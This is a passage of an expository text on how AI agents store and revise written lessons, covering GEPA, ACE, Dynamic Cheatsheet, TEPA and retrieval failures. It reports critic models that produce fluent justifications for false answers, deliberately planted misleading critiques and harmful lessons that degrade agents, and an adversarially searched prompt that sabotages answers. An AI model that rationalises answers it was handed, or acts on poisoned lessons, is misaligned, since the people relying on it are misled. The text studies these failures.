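Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, remove the doubt about the verdict by starting from questions with known answers. One agent answers a training question. A critic, which runs on the same model, then receives the question, the agent's answer and the correct answer, and writes a critique in three fields:

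- The assertion restates the correct answer and judges whether the agent got it right.
- The rationale explains why the answer is correct in this case.
- The reflection draws a general lesson that might apply to similar questions.

Hassell and colleagues have the critic state the correct answer before it writes the critique, because critics sometimes defended their own wrong answer even after reading the correct one. This step reduced the problem considerably.

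The critiques go into two stores. The episodic store keeps each critique with its question, and the software retrieves the five most similar cases for each new question. For the semantic store, a model condenses all the critiques for a dataset into a single list of advice. Using both stores raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points over the model alone, across six models and seven datasets that range from medical statements to people's taste in films. Part of this gain came from seeing solved examples. Compared with an agent that saw similar cases with their correct answers but no critiques, the gain was 4.6 points, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. The general advice alone did no better than the solved examples.

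The critiques clearly show how an explanation can differ from a cause, because the critic is told to explain why the given answer is correct. In two critiques, a Qwen3 model explained answers to puzzles about sorting objects. The rules sort "medium priority" items by height and "low priority" items by number of letters, but the puzzles give a priority only for the bookshelf. The model justified the first answer by classifying all the other objects, including a chair, as medium priority, and the second by classifying a sofa, a shoe and an ant as low priority. Each explanation fits its answer, but the puzzles support neither classification, and sorting by height alone would give both answers.

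Hassell and colleagues also deliberately gave the critic false answers. It wrote critiques supporting them, which the answering agents mostly accepted. GPT-5 sorted 82 per cent of the puzzle lists correctly on its own, 100 per cent with truthful critiques, and 26 per cent with misleading ones. On technical medical statements, its accuracy fell from 70 per cent to under 1 per cent. This test is harsher than ordinary use, because each critique addressed the same question the agent had to answer and named an answer. Still, the critic could evidently argue for whichever answer it received, so a fluent rationale is no evidence that the answer is right.

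Advice can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. On the sorting puzzles, the small reasoning model GPT-oss-20B scored 34 per cent with solved examples and 72 per cent with the general advice. Hassell and colleagues attribute the better result to length. The model ran out of tokens before answering 60 per cent of the questions with solved examples, compared with 12 per cent with the advice. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the advice contained good sorting rules.

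Condensing critiques into a list of advice also makes the advice harder to trace. Each critique belongs to one question, but the list for the puzzles draws on 250 critiques, and the instructions for writing it don't require sources. For example, one item in a Qwen3 model's list is to break ties alphabetically. To find its source, an auditor would have to search the critiques for a case that might have suggested it.

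### Search over instructions

In the methods so far, a model writes a lesson and the software stores it. A designer can instead treat each rewritten instruction as a candidate, try it out, and keep it only if the score improves. GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, does this for systems that call a language model in several places, each with its own prompt. They call each of these places a module. GEPA needs a set of training tasks, a way to score the results, and a limit on the number of rollouts (runs of the system on a task). It works as follows:

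1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Put the original system into a pool of candidates and score it on every task in the selection set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool, and choose one of its modules. The modules take turns.
3. Run the candidate on a minibatch, a few tasks drawn at random from the feedback set. Record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
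4. Give all of this to a model along with the module's current prompt. The model works out what in the prompt led to the good and bad results and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the changed system on the same minibatch. If its average score isn't higher than before, discard it.
6. Otherwise score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool, with a record of which candidate it came from.
7. Go back to step 2 until the rollouts run out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

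The choice of candidate in step 2 matters a great deal. Always picking the one with the best average tends to trap the search, which then spends its budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA looks at each task separately. Suppose an engineer used it for the expense agent and had three candidates, scored on three claims:

| Candidate | Hotel claim | Train claim | Foreign-currency claim | Average |
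|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

A and C share the best score on the hotel claim, A is best on the train claim, and B is best on the foreign one. GEPA drops C because A is at least as good on every claim and better on one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. GEPA picks the next candidate from the front at random, weighted by the number of claims on which each is best, so it picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B has a lower average but contains a lesson about foreign currency, and this rule gives GEPA a chance to develop it. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, the rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the same procedure always picked the best candidate.

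In a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, GEPA replaced a one-line prompt with one that fills most of a page when run on GPT-4.1 Mini. The system searches once using the user's question and summarises what it finds. A module then writes a second query for whatever is still missing, a step known as the second hop. The engineers' seed prompt for this module was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's prompt explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second query should target a related or broader subject mentioned in the summary. It warns against paraphrasing the question or asking again for known facts. It also includes examples. In one, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the module should search for the region with a query such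 as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

This prompt states its reasons, and a person can read it and agree with it. The Madeira example looks like a leftover from a particular training question. GEPA records the prompt's ancestry back to the seed, so comparing each prompt with its parent shows when each sentence was added. Agrawal and colleagues draw such a family tree for a privacy task and note what changed at each step. But to trace a sentence to the rollouts that prompted it, an engineer would also have to keep the minibatch and feedback from that step.

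Because the modules take turns in step 2, the reflecting model gets the prompt of whichever module is next, whether or not that module caused the failure. If the first search returned useless articles, the model may still add a rule to the prompt for the second search. That rule might compensate for the fault and raise the score, and a later reader would wrongly conclude that the second search had been the weak point.

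The minibatch test can also let useless edits through. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the system solves each of the three tasks in a minibatch with probability one half. The old and new prompts then solve the same number of tasks with probability 20/64. Otherwise, the new prompt is equally likely to do better or worse, so the edit passes with probability 22/64, or about 34 per cent. Scoring the surviving prompts on the whole selection set removes much of this luck, but it tests each prompt as a whole, so a false or empty sentence can survive alongside useful ones.

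### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods on six benchmarks. One was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model try each task several times and adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. The other was MIPROv2, an earlier program that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the scores were:

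| Benchmark | Original system | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims across articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
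| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

The main claim is that GEPA beats GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The largest gap in the paper's table is 19 points, on HotpotQA. GRPO did better on AIME-2025 by 6 points, or about two of the benchmark's 30 problems.

The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's full search there took 3,593 rollouts, and its average over the six benchmarks was 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA used most of these to score candidate prompts. It's unclear whether 24,000 rollouts were enough for GRPO, since Agrawal and colleagues mention recent work that used hundreds of thousands. They trained LoRA add-ons for GRPO, and they report a similar result when they trained all the weights. The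 comparison supports the claim that text can be a much more efficient way to learn from a few thousand attempts, but it doesn't show which method would do better with unlimited attempts.

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark, by 7 points on average with Qwen3 8B and by 6.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also worked with GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average by 9 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This is decent evidence that much of the prompts' content is about the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

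An instruction that scores well during the search can still be a poor one. A variant of GEPA called Merge also combines module prompts from different branches of the family tree. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, this variant picked a system for its results on the selection set, but that system scored 28.2 on the test questions, almost 9 points below the original system.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search, rewarding prompts that made a model fail. They required that the prompt still state the task correctly and not contradict it. The resulting prompt for GPT-5 Mini contained ordinary instructions for answering a mathematics problem, along with statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, and most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction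 instead of an answer. Few human reviewers would have predicted that from reading the prompt. A search that rewards success also selects prompts by their scores, so it too can keep a sentence whose effect has nothing to do with its meaning. Some optimized prompts do read as nonsense.

### Criticism passed backwards, and smaller notebooks

*TextGrad* (2024) takes the comparison with gradients more literally. Neural-network training works backwards from the error at the output, computing how much each earlier part contributed. TextGrad does the same with written criticism. It represents a system as a graph of variables such as prompts, intermediate answers and the final output. A language model starts with a criticism of the output and works back through the graph. For each variable, it reads what the variable helped to produce and the criticism of that result, then writes a criticism of the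 variable.

In the expense agent, "The cost centre is wrong" would become "The summary of the receipt left out that this was a train journey", and then "The prompt for summaries should ask for the type of expense". Each part gets its own criticism, so blame doesn't depend on which part's turn it is. But each criticism builds on the previous one, so a mistaken criticism near the output carries over into the criticisms of all earlier parts. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison using GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad improved the average score by 6.1 points, half as much as GEPA.

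TextGrad has no step to check whether its reasoning is valid, so *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds one. A model splits the reasoning into steps and writes several variants of each, and a majority vote decides between them. Accuracy rose from 68.2 to 70.4 per cent, with about six extra model calls on average. Voting removes mistakes that appear in only one run, but not those the model makes every time, because all the votes come from language models and none from a new experiment.

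*Textual Stochastic Gradient Descent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an agent that searches for better versions of a notebook of lessons. The agent adds a note when it fails a problem, corrects notes that misled it and removes redundant ones. It keeps a change only if the change also helps on similar problems. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy and cut the notebook from hundreds of entries to about thirty rules. An auditor can read thirty rules in a few minutes. But after many corrections, a rule's wording may come from several problems, and the auditor can't see that from the list unless the system keeps the history.

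### A false lesson that raises the score

An auditor can use the words "Source: claim 17, rejected" on line 3 to find the right log, but those words don't establish that the missing code caused the rejection. To establish that, someone would have to resubmit claim 17 with a code and nothing else changed. Reflexion and ReasoningBank store their lessons without any such check, and Hassell and colleagues' critic explains an answer it already has. GEPA does rerun the same tasks after an edit, but this measures how the new prompt affects the score, which can rise even if the diagnosis behind the edit was wrong.

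Suppose the accounting system loads the day's exchange rates at 11:00. If the agent submits a foreign-currency claim earlier than that, the system rejects it with the message "processing error". The agent handles 20 claims a week, 12 domestic and 8 foreign, and submits half of each kind in the early morning and half in the afternoon. Four foreign claims fail every week, so its success rate is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The model reads the logs, notices that all the failures happened in the morning, and writes:

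> 4. Submit claims after noon. Managers don't approve anything in the morning.

The second sentence is false, because managers had nothing to do with the rejections. Yet the next week all 20 claims go through, and any procedure that keeps what scores well will keep line 4. A correct note, "Submit foreign-currency claims after 11:00, when the exchange rates load", would also have scored 20 out of 20, so comparing scores wouldn't show which note was correct. If the model had written only "The system loads exchange rates at 11:00", the agent might not have changed its behaviour. The score would then have stayed at 80 per cent, and a test like GEPA's would have rejected the sentence even though it was true.

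The false lesson causes problems that the score doesn't measure. Six domestic claims a week now wait until the afternoon for no reason. If the company moves the loading time to 15:00, claims will start to fail again, and an operator who reads line 4 will ask the managers about it. Or the operator may learn that managers do approve claims in the morning and delete the line. That is the right decision given its wording, but four claims will fail the following week.

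A single domestic claim submitted at 9:00 would have gone through without trouble and exposed the error. But an agent that follows line 4 never submits anything in the morning, so its own experience will never contradict it. Each week, another 20 successful claims seem to confirm the lesson.

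## How the stored text is revised, how it decays and how it is retrieved

Lessons rarely stay as the model first wrote them, because the software merges, rewords and deletes lines as experience accumulates. Some lines also become false over time. Before each task, the software retrieves only a few lines from the file into the model's context. A person who opens the expense agent's file on Friday may therefore read a text quite different from the one the agent used for Thursday's claim.

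### Rewriting the whole notebook

The simplest way to revise notes is to give a model all of them and ask for a better version. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a system that does this after every question:

y(i) = Gen(x(i), M(i))

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i))

The generator (Gen) answers question x(i) with the current notebook M(i) in its context. The curator (Cur) then reads the notebook, the question and the answer, and writes the next notebook. In the experiments, both are the same model with different instructions. The curator never receives the correct answer, so it has to judge whether a solution worked. It keeps what looks useful for other questions, corrects or removes entries that look faulty, and tries to keep the text short.

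In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved 10 per cent of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 19 per cent with the system's instructions but an empty notebook. With a working notebook it solved 99 per cent. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination. The curator saved it, and GPT-4o used it from then on. This notebook is about as transparent as learned text can be, because a programmer can run the stored program and check it.

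The method helped other models less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working the same puzzles by hand, and its accuracy went from 12 to 14 per cent. It improved more on the 30 questions of a mathematics competition, from 23 to 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini gained little because it produced too few correct solutions and its notebook filled up with flawed ones.

The 99 per cent figure comes from a second version of the system, which revises the notebook before answering each question. The software finds the three earlier questions most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to rewrite the notebook, and then the generator answers. An auditor who wanted to find out what guided the answer to question 40 would need a copy of the notebook from that moment, because the curator rewrites it again for question 41.

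### Context collapse

Every full rewrite risks damaging the whole stored text. Zhang and colleagues, who built ACE, saw such damage when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and a file system.

| | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without notes | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
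| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

Context collapse occurs when a model that has to reproduce a long text in full returns a short summary instead. In one case, a single rewrite removed more than 99 per cent of an agent's notes and left it worse off than it would have been with none. Anyone tracking the length of the file would notice the loss, but a person who read only the remaining 122 tokens, about a paragraph, might find them clear and not suspect that anything was missing.

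The figures describe one run, and they come from researchers presenting a rival method. In the same paper, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average score over all of AppWorld from 42.4 to 51.9, so notes that a model rewrites in full can still be much better than no notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a problem other than collapse. In experiments that include generated grid puzzles, notes deteriorated as models kept updating them. The paper rules out context length as the cause. Compressing the notes later reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

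Agents that share a text can also erase each other's work. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Anthropic's research on agent memory, describes agents that updated a shared table of contract terms at the same time. The finished table contained 41 of the 57 required facts. A second version, with a separate page for each contract and the terms quoted word for word, contained all 57.

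### Editing one entry at a time

ACE keeps its stored text, which Zhang and colleagues call a playbook, as a list of separate entries, and changes only the ones that need it. A language model plays three roles, and ordinary code does the rest:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and whatever feedback there is, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds, up to five in the experiments.
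3. The Curator turns the lessons into a small set of proposed entries, called a delta.
4. Code merges the delta into the playbook. It appends entries with new identifiers and updates existing ones in place.
5. The software computes a vector for each entry, compares the vectors, and removes entries that repeat others. It can do this after every merge or wait until the playbook outgrows the context.

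Developers can run this loop on training tasks before release, which Zhang and colleagues call offline adaptation, or let it run while the agent works, which they call online adaptation. In ACE's format, line 3 of the expense agent's notes might look like this:

> [exp-003] helpful: 6, harmful: 1. Claims above $75 need an approval code.

ACE gives each playbook entry an identifier, so a reader can follow that entry through every version. An update leaves existing entries unchanged unless it specifies them by identifier. After a full rewrite, nobody can be sure whether a sentence is new or an old one reworded.

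The two counters tally the model's own opinions of an entry. The expense agent's false lesson that managers approve nothing in the morning would get another "helpful" mark whenever a foreign claim was approved in the afternoon. A high "helpful" count means that the model has often credited the entry with a success, which is weaker evidence than comparing results on the same task with and without the entry.

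Removing duplicates is also risky, because texts with similar vectors can have different meanings. For example, "Claims above $75 need an approval code" and "Claims above $750 need a director's signature" share a topic and most of their wording. Software set to catch every real duplicate might also delete one of these rules.

### ACE's gains and losses

With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the AppWorld averages were:

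| Method | Reflector or optimiser sees correct solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without learning | – | 42.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, offline | yes | 46.0 |
| GEPA, offline | yes | 46.4 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | no | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 51.9 |
| ACE, online | no | 59.5 |

ACE lost only about two points without the correct solutions, because AppWorld still gives the agent useful feedback by showing whether its code runs or fails. A version without the Reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks still scored 55.1 offline, so most of the gain came from the rest of the design. Editing entries is also much faster than rewriting everything. On FiNER, the test of labelling terms in financial documents, online updates took 5,503 seconds with ACE and 65,104 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

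FiNER is also the test on which ACE lost accuracy when it learned online without correct answers. The model has to choose among 139 labels, and it had no feedback on whether its choices were right. ACE scored 67.3 per cent, slightly below Dynamic Cheatsheet's 68.3. On Formula, a test of financial calculations, ACE rose from 67.5 to 78.5 per cent without correct answers, while Dynamic Cheatsheet fell to 62.5. Editing by entry protects notes from being lost in a rewrite, but it doesn't correct lessons that are wrong.

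In offline tests on FiNER with correct answers available, Zhang and colleagues also periodically replaced the Reflector with one instructed to produce harmful lessons. When they did this at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent, below the 70.7 per cent of the model alone. When they did it at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent without any replacement. As with ReasoningBank's mislabelled attempts, the score is a poor guide to how many entries are bad.

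A person could find them by reading the playbook, but ACE's playbooks are long by design. On AppWorld, the average input per task more than doubled, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens over all the model's calls. Zhang and colleagues defend this length, arguing that optimisers that favour short prompts throw away useful detail and that language models can pick out what matters from a long text by themselves.

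Experience with newer models complicates this view. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in its programming agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The two claims could both be true, because Anthropic cut a product's general instructions, while ACE's entries record details of particular apps and documents. But Anthropic's result shows that much of a long, readable text can have no measurable effect on performance.

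### Notes that used to be true

An accurate note can become false when the facts change. Bronsdon (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* that his agent told him a vendor's approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it. A seller of memory software sponsors his newsletter, which also cites a study in which an agent with a simple memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

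Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, obtained those figures from a simulation that contained no language model. In each run, a simple program faced 160 tasks and had to choose a tool for each. A hidden rule determined which tool would work. The rule held steady for the first 40 tasks, changed slightly in the next 40, reversed in the third 40, and returned in the last 40. The tasks looked much the same throughout, so the program could detect a change only from its successes and failures. The researchers ran this 50 times with different random seeds and compared several kinds of memory. During the reversal, the success rates were:

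| Memory | How it treats old entries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stores nothing | 0.309 |
| Append-only | Keeps every entry available | 0.210 |
| Last write wins | Replaces an entry after a success with a different tool | 0.210 |
| Reactive forgetting | Clears the memory after it detects failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | Retires the entries that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 |

Last write wins did no better than append-only because it replaces an entry only after a success, and a program that keeps following an old entry rarely tries the tool that would now succeed. The expense agent's false rule about mornings survives for the same reason.

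TEPA splits each entry into a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and a value, which is what it claims. For line 3, the key could be "limit for approval codes" and the value "$75". The software counts how often later evidence supports the entry (s) and how often it conflicts with it (f), and estimates the probability that the entry is still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate drops below 0.34 with at least three outcomes recorded for that key. Old, trusted entries need the second condition. An entry with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradictions before q fell below 0.3, but one success in three recent outcomes is already under 0.34. Retired entries go to an archive, where an auditor can still read them but retrieval ignores them. TEPA's score of 0.950 is 38 of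 the 40 tasks, and its errors came mostly just after the reversal, before enough contradictions had accumulated.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when outdated notes make an agent worse than one without memory. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval delivers an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does net harm if:

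ξη > b

Suppose retrieval returns an outdated line in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 60 per cent of the time. That causes errors in 30 per cent of tasks, so the correct notes would have to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points to offset them.

The 0.21 therefore does not estimate how real agents perform. A language model might doubt a note that clashes with what it sees, which would lower η. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model to answer questions about facts that changed during a long text. Append-only memory scored 58.3 per cent, while TEPA and simply keeping the newest version of each fact both scored 89.0. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4 per cent and append-only memory 8. On a much longer text, TEPA got none right, while append-only memory got 35 per cent. In a simulation of changing user preferences, an extended version of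 TEPA did no better over the whole run than having no memory.

TEPA also depends on having a key for every note. In the simulation, the keys came from a fixed scheme, and corrupting 20 per cent of them reduced success during the reversal from 0.950 to 0.777. Notes in free language don't come with keys. If the agent stores "Since March, managers only sign for larger amounts", the software has to link this sentence to line 3 before it can retire anything.

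Other notes are wrong from the start. Lorica describes an incorrect note about a location that kept sending an agent the wrong way until a review between tasks caught it. Bronsdon reports that Anthropic and OpenAI followed the open agent project Hermes this year in offering such reviews as "dreaming", a background process that reviews and rewrites an agent's memories between sessions. Such a review can remove errors, but it is another rewrite by a language model and can also lose correct notes. Version history limits the damage. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so an operator can go back to an earlier one.

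Researchers have paid less attention to correcting and undoing what an agent has stored than to storing and finding it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and recorded which stages of a memory's life each work covers. Many works cover several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
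| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back (undoing a change and its effects) | 27 | 6% |

None of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates rather than a census. They searched especially hard for work on auditing, deletion and rollback, so these neglected stages probably make up a smaller share of the whole field than of their sample. Still, the share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

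### Finding notes by their vectors

A store that grows for months soon holds more than the agent can usefully read before each task. Many systems choose entries by embedding similarity. An embedding is a vector that stands for a text. A separate neural network produces it, and training has adjusted that network so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

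cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. If each vector had two numbers, a request at (0.8, 0.6) and a note at (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, making them very similar. A note at (−0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0 with the same request. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suzgun and colleagues used a commercial embedding model from OpenAI to find their three similar questions, and found that retrieving five or seven instead made little difference.

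Similarity of subject is a reasonable but fallible guess at whether a note is useful. The expense agent needs line 3 for a $210 train ticket because 210 is more than 75, and a comparison of subjects may well miss that. Comparing subjects also doesn't identify outdated notes because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an old value is just as relevant to the question as the new one.

### A ranking of three notes

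Designers can combine similarity with other signals. Park and colleagues, for example, add scores for recency, importance and relevance, after rescaling each so that the lowest value among the notes is 0 and the highest is 1.

Suppose the expense agent uses this score and has room for two notes. An employee writes, "Please file this receipt for a train ticket, $210." The agent last used the note on cost centres 2 hours ago, the one on PDF files 24 hours ago, and the one on approval codes 72 hours ago. A note's recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since its last use. The importance ratings and similarities are invented. Each cell shows the original value, then an arrow, then the rescaled value.

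| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Travel claims go to cost centre 4100. | 0.99 → 1.00 | 5 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 2. The form accepts receipts as PDF files only. | 0.89 → 0.65 | 4 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 3. Claims above $75 need an approval code. | 0.70 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

Notes 1 and 2 go into the context. Note 3 stays in the file, although it has by far the highest importance rating and is the only one that would prevent a rejection. If the agent had last used it one hour ago instead of 72, it would have ranked first with a score of 2.00, ahead of note 1 with 1.95. Recency is measured from the last use, so a note that isn't retrieved scores lower every hour.

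Rescaling also lets an unrelated note change which other notes reach the model, and nothing in the notes' wording would lead anyone to expect this. Suppose there is a fourth note, "The finance team's summer party is on 12 July", with an importance of 4, a similarity of 0.05 and no use for 30 days. It scores 0 on all three parts and comes last, but it extends the scales for recency and relevance downward, so note 3 is no longer at the bottom of either. The totals become 2.10 for note 1, 2.08 for note 3 and 1.89 for note 2, and the approval rule now reaches the model. If an operator later deletes the note about the party, the rule no longer reaches the model and the next large claim fails.

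### Rules that never reached the model

Retrieval also fails in much simpler ways. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested agents on 25 types of puzzle, each with a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. Each agent met every type eight times, in mixed order and with long gaps. The grid was new every time, so the agent could reuse the rule but not an earlier answer. It received one penalty point for each worked example it requested and for each wrong answer, and 16 penalty points if it failed the puzzle. An agent with perfect memory would receive penalty points only on its first meeting with each type.

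One of the agents ran the model GLM-5.3 Flash in a harness called prime-agent. It wrote a rule in words for every type of puzzle. But the harness showed the model only six stored entries at a time, and chose them before the puzzle arrived. Puzzles of a known type came up again 154 times, and the harness showed the model the right rule in 40 of those cases (26 per cent).

The agent still solved nearly every puzzle, because it could buy examples and work out the rule again. Once it had met every type, it spent 13.6 per cent of the budget per solved puzzle, compared with 17.5 per cent for the same agent with its memory wiped before each puzzle. The failure of retrieval was therefore not visible in the success rate. An observer who found the right rule in the file and a correct answer in the log could easily have concluded that the rule led to the answer, although in most cases the model had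 never received the rule.

Every puzzle came with a label for its type, so a lookup by label would have found the rule without better embeddings. Lenton and colleagues also explicitly told the agent to write a program for each type, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. Memory then reduced what the agent spent on new puzzles of the known types by 74 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the harness's own instructions.

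With another model, GPT-6 Luna, the researchers compared three harnesses and found a different fault in each:

- In prime-agent, an entry lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global, which it never did.
- Hermes-agent loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce the cost.
- OpenClaw never moved a single note into its lasting memory.

The puzzles are unlike office work, and Lenton and colleagues leave open how well the harnesses learn on other tasks. The first author's employer also builds agent systems, though none of these three. Still, the faults are in specific steps of the software that can be checked, and someone who read only the notes would not see any of them.

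*Organon* (2026) describes a similar fault in an agent for scientific discovery that passed a digest of earlier reports to its workers. On one task, the digest took only the first line of each report, which was always the same standard preamble, so it had no useful content. The agent eventually detected the problem from its effects and switched to the line that described the change. Retrieval can also deliver irrelevant material. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 8,000 recorded attempts at software repairs and found that most of the memory entries that reached the agents were irrelevant to the task.

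Keeping fewer notes makes the selection easier. In an experiment that Lorica reports, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could see anyway. It may have been the better model, so the comparison doesn't prove that fewer files caused its success. But a person can read 10 files in full, and is much less likely to overlook the one that matters than with 413.

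### The text behind a single action

Stored text can affect an action only if retrieval selects it for that action. The selected text is M(x) in the formula for using stored text. In the systems that *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) examined, between 11 and 67 per cent of memories ended up inactive, meaning that the software kept them but excluded them from retrieval. Someone who reads the whole store learns what the agent has recorded, but they need the context of the specific call to learn what text the agent was given when it filed a particular claim.

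A log of the selected entries would show which notes the agent retrieved, but not why it selected them. In the train ticket example, the log could show that note 3 had a similarity of 0.30 to the request and note 2 had 0.70. These figures are calculated from vectors whose individual numbers a person can't interpret. An engineer can reword the request and see how the similarities change, but that requires experimenting on a neural network rather than reading notes. An agent whose lessons are all in plain English may therefore still depend on unreadable numbers to decide which lessons apply.

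Some systems retrieve text without embeddings. With the memory tool that Anthropic offers developers, Claude checks a directory of files before it starts a task and opens, edits or deletes files itself. A log of the files it opened is easier to follow than a list of similarity scores. However, the model's weights now determine which files it opens. If Claude doesn't open the file with the approval rule, the rule has no effect on the claim.

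## Whether agents act on what their notes say

Suppose retrieval works, the line about approval codes is in the context when a $140 hotel bill arrives, and the agent asks the manager for a code. It may have asked because of the line or out of a general habit. Researchers can test whether the line caused the request by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. They have run such experiments on many agents, and the results depend heavily on the kind of text they changed.

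### Ways to damage a note

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on raw experience (logs of successful attempts) and on condensed experience (lessons distilled from attempts). They removed each kind completely or replaced it with a damaged version. If the context for the hotel bill contained the log of an earlier train claim as well as the line, the versions might look like this:

| Version | Log of the train claim | Lesson |
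|---|---|---|
| Original | "Earlier claim: read receipt, $210; request code; enter code; submit; accepted." | "Lessons: Claims above $75 need an approval code." |
| Removed | No log and no heading | No lesson and no heading |
| Empty | "Earlier claim:" and nothing after it | "Lessons:" and nothing after it |
| Shuffled | "Earlier claim: accepted; enter code; read receipt, $210; submit; request code." | Not used |
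| Corrupted | Not used | "Lessons: Claims above [ERROR] need an approval [ERROR]." |
| Irrelevant | The log of booking a meeting room | "Lessons: Rivers flow downhill." |
| Filler | Not used | "Lessons: \*\*\* … ###" |

Emptying a section leaves its heading in place, so comparing this with removing the whole section shows whether a section's presence alone has an effect. Shuffling a log keeps every word but loses the order in which the steps led to the result. Zhao and colleagues didn't shuffle lessons, because lessons have no fixed order.

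If the agent submits the hotel bill without a code after filler text replaces the lesson, its behaviour depended on the lesson. If it still asks for a code, the lesson made no difference to how it handled this bill. The same information may be in the log, or the model may ask for approval anyway. A single run proves little either way, because a model that picks its words partly at random can act differently on two runs with the same context.

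The corrupted version is a fairly weak test. The study's appendix mentions reversed causal relations and altered conditions, but its example only replaces a few words with error tags, leaving most of the advice legible. Changing the $75 threshold to $500 would be more informative. An agent that acts on the note should then submit the $140 bill without a code, which it would not do if it were simply asking for approval out of habit.

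### Four agents with damaged experience

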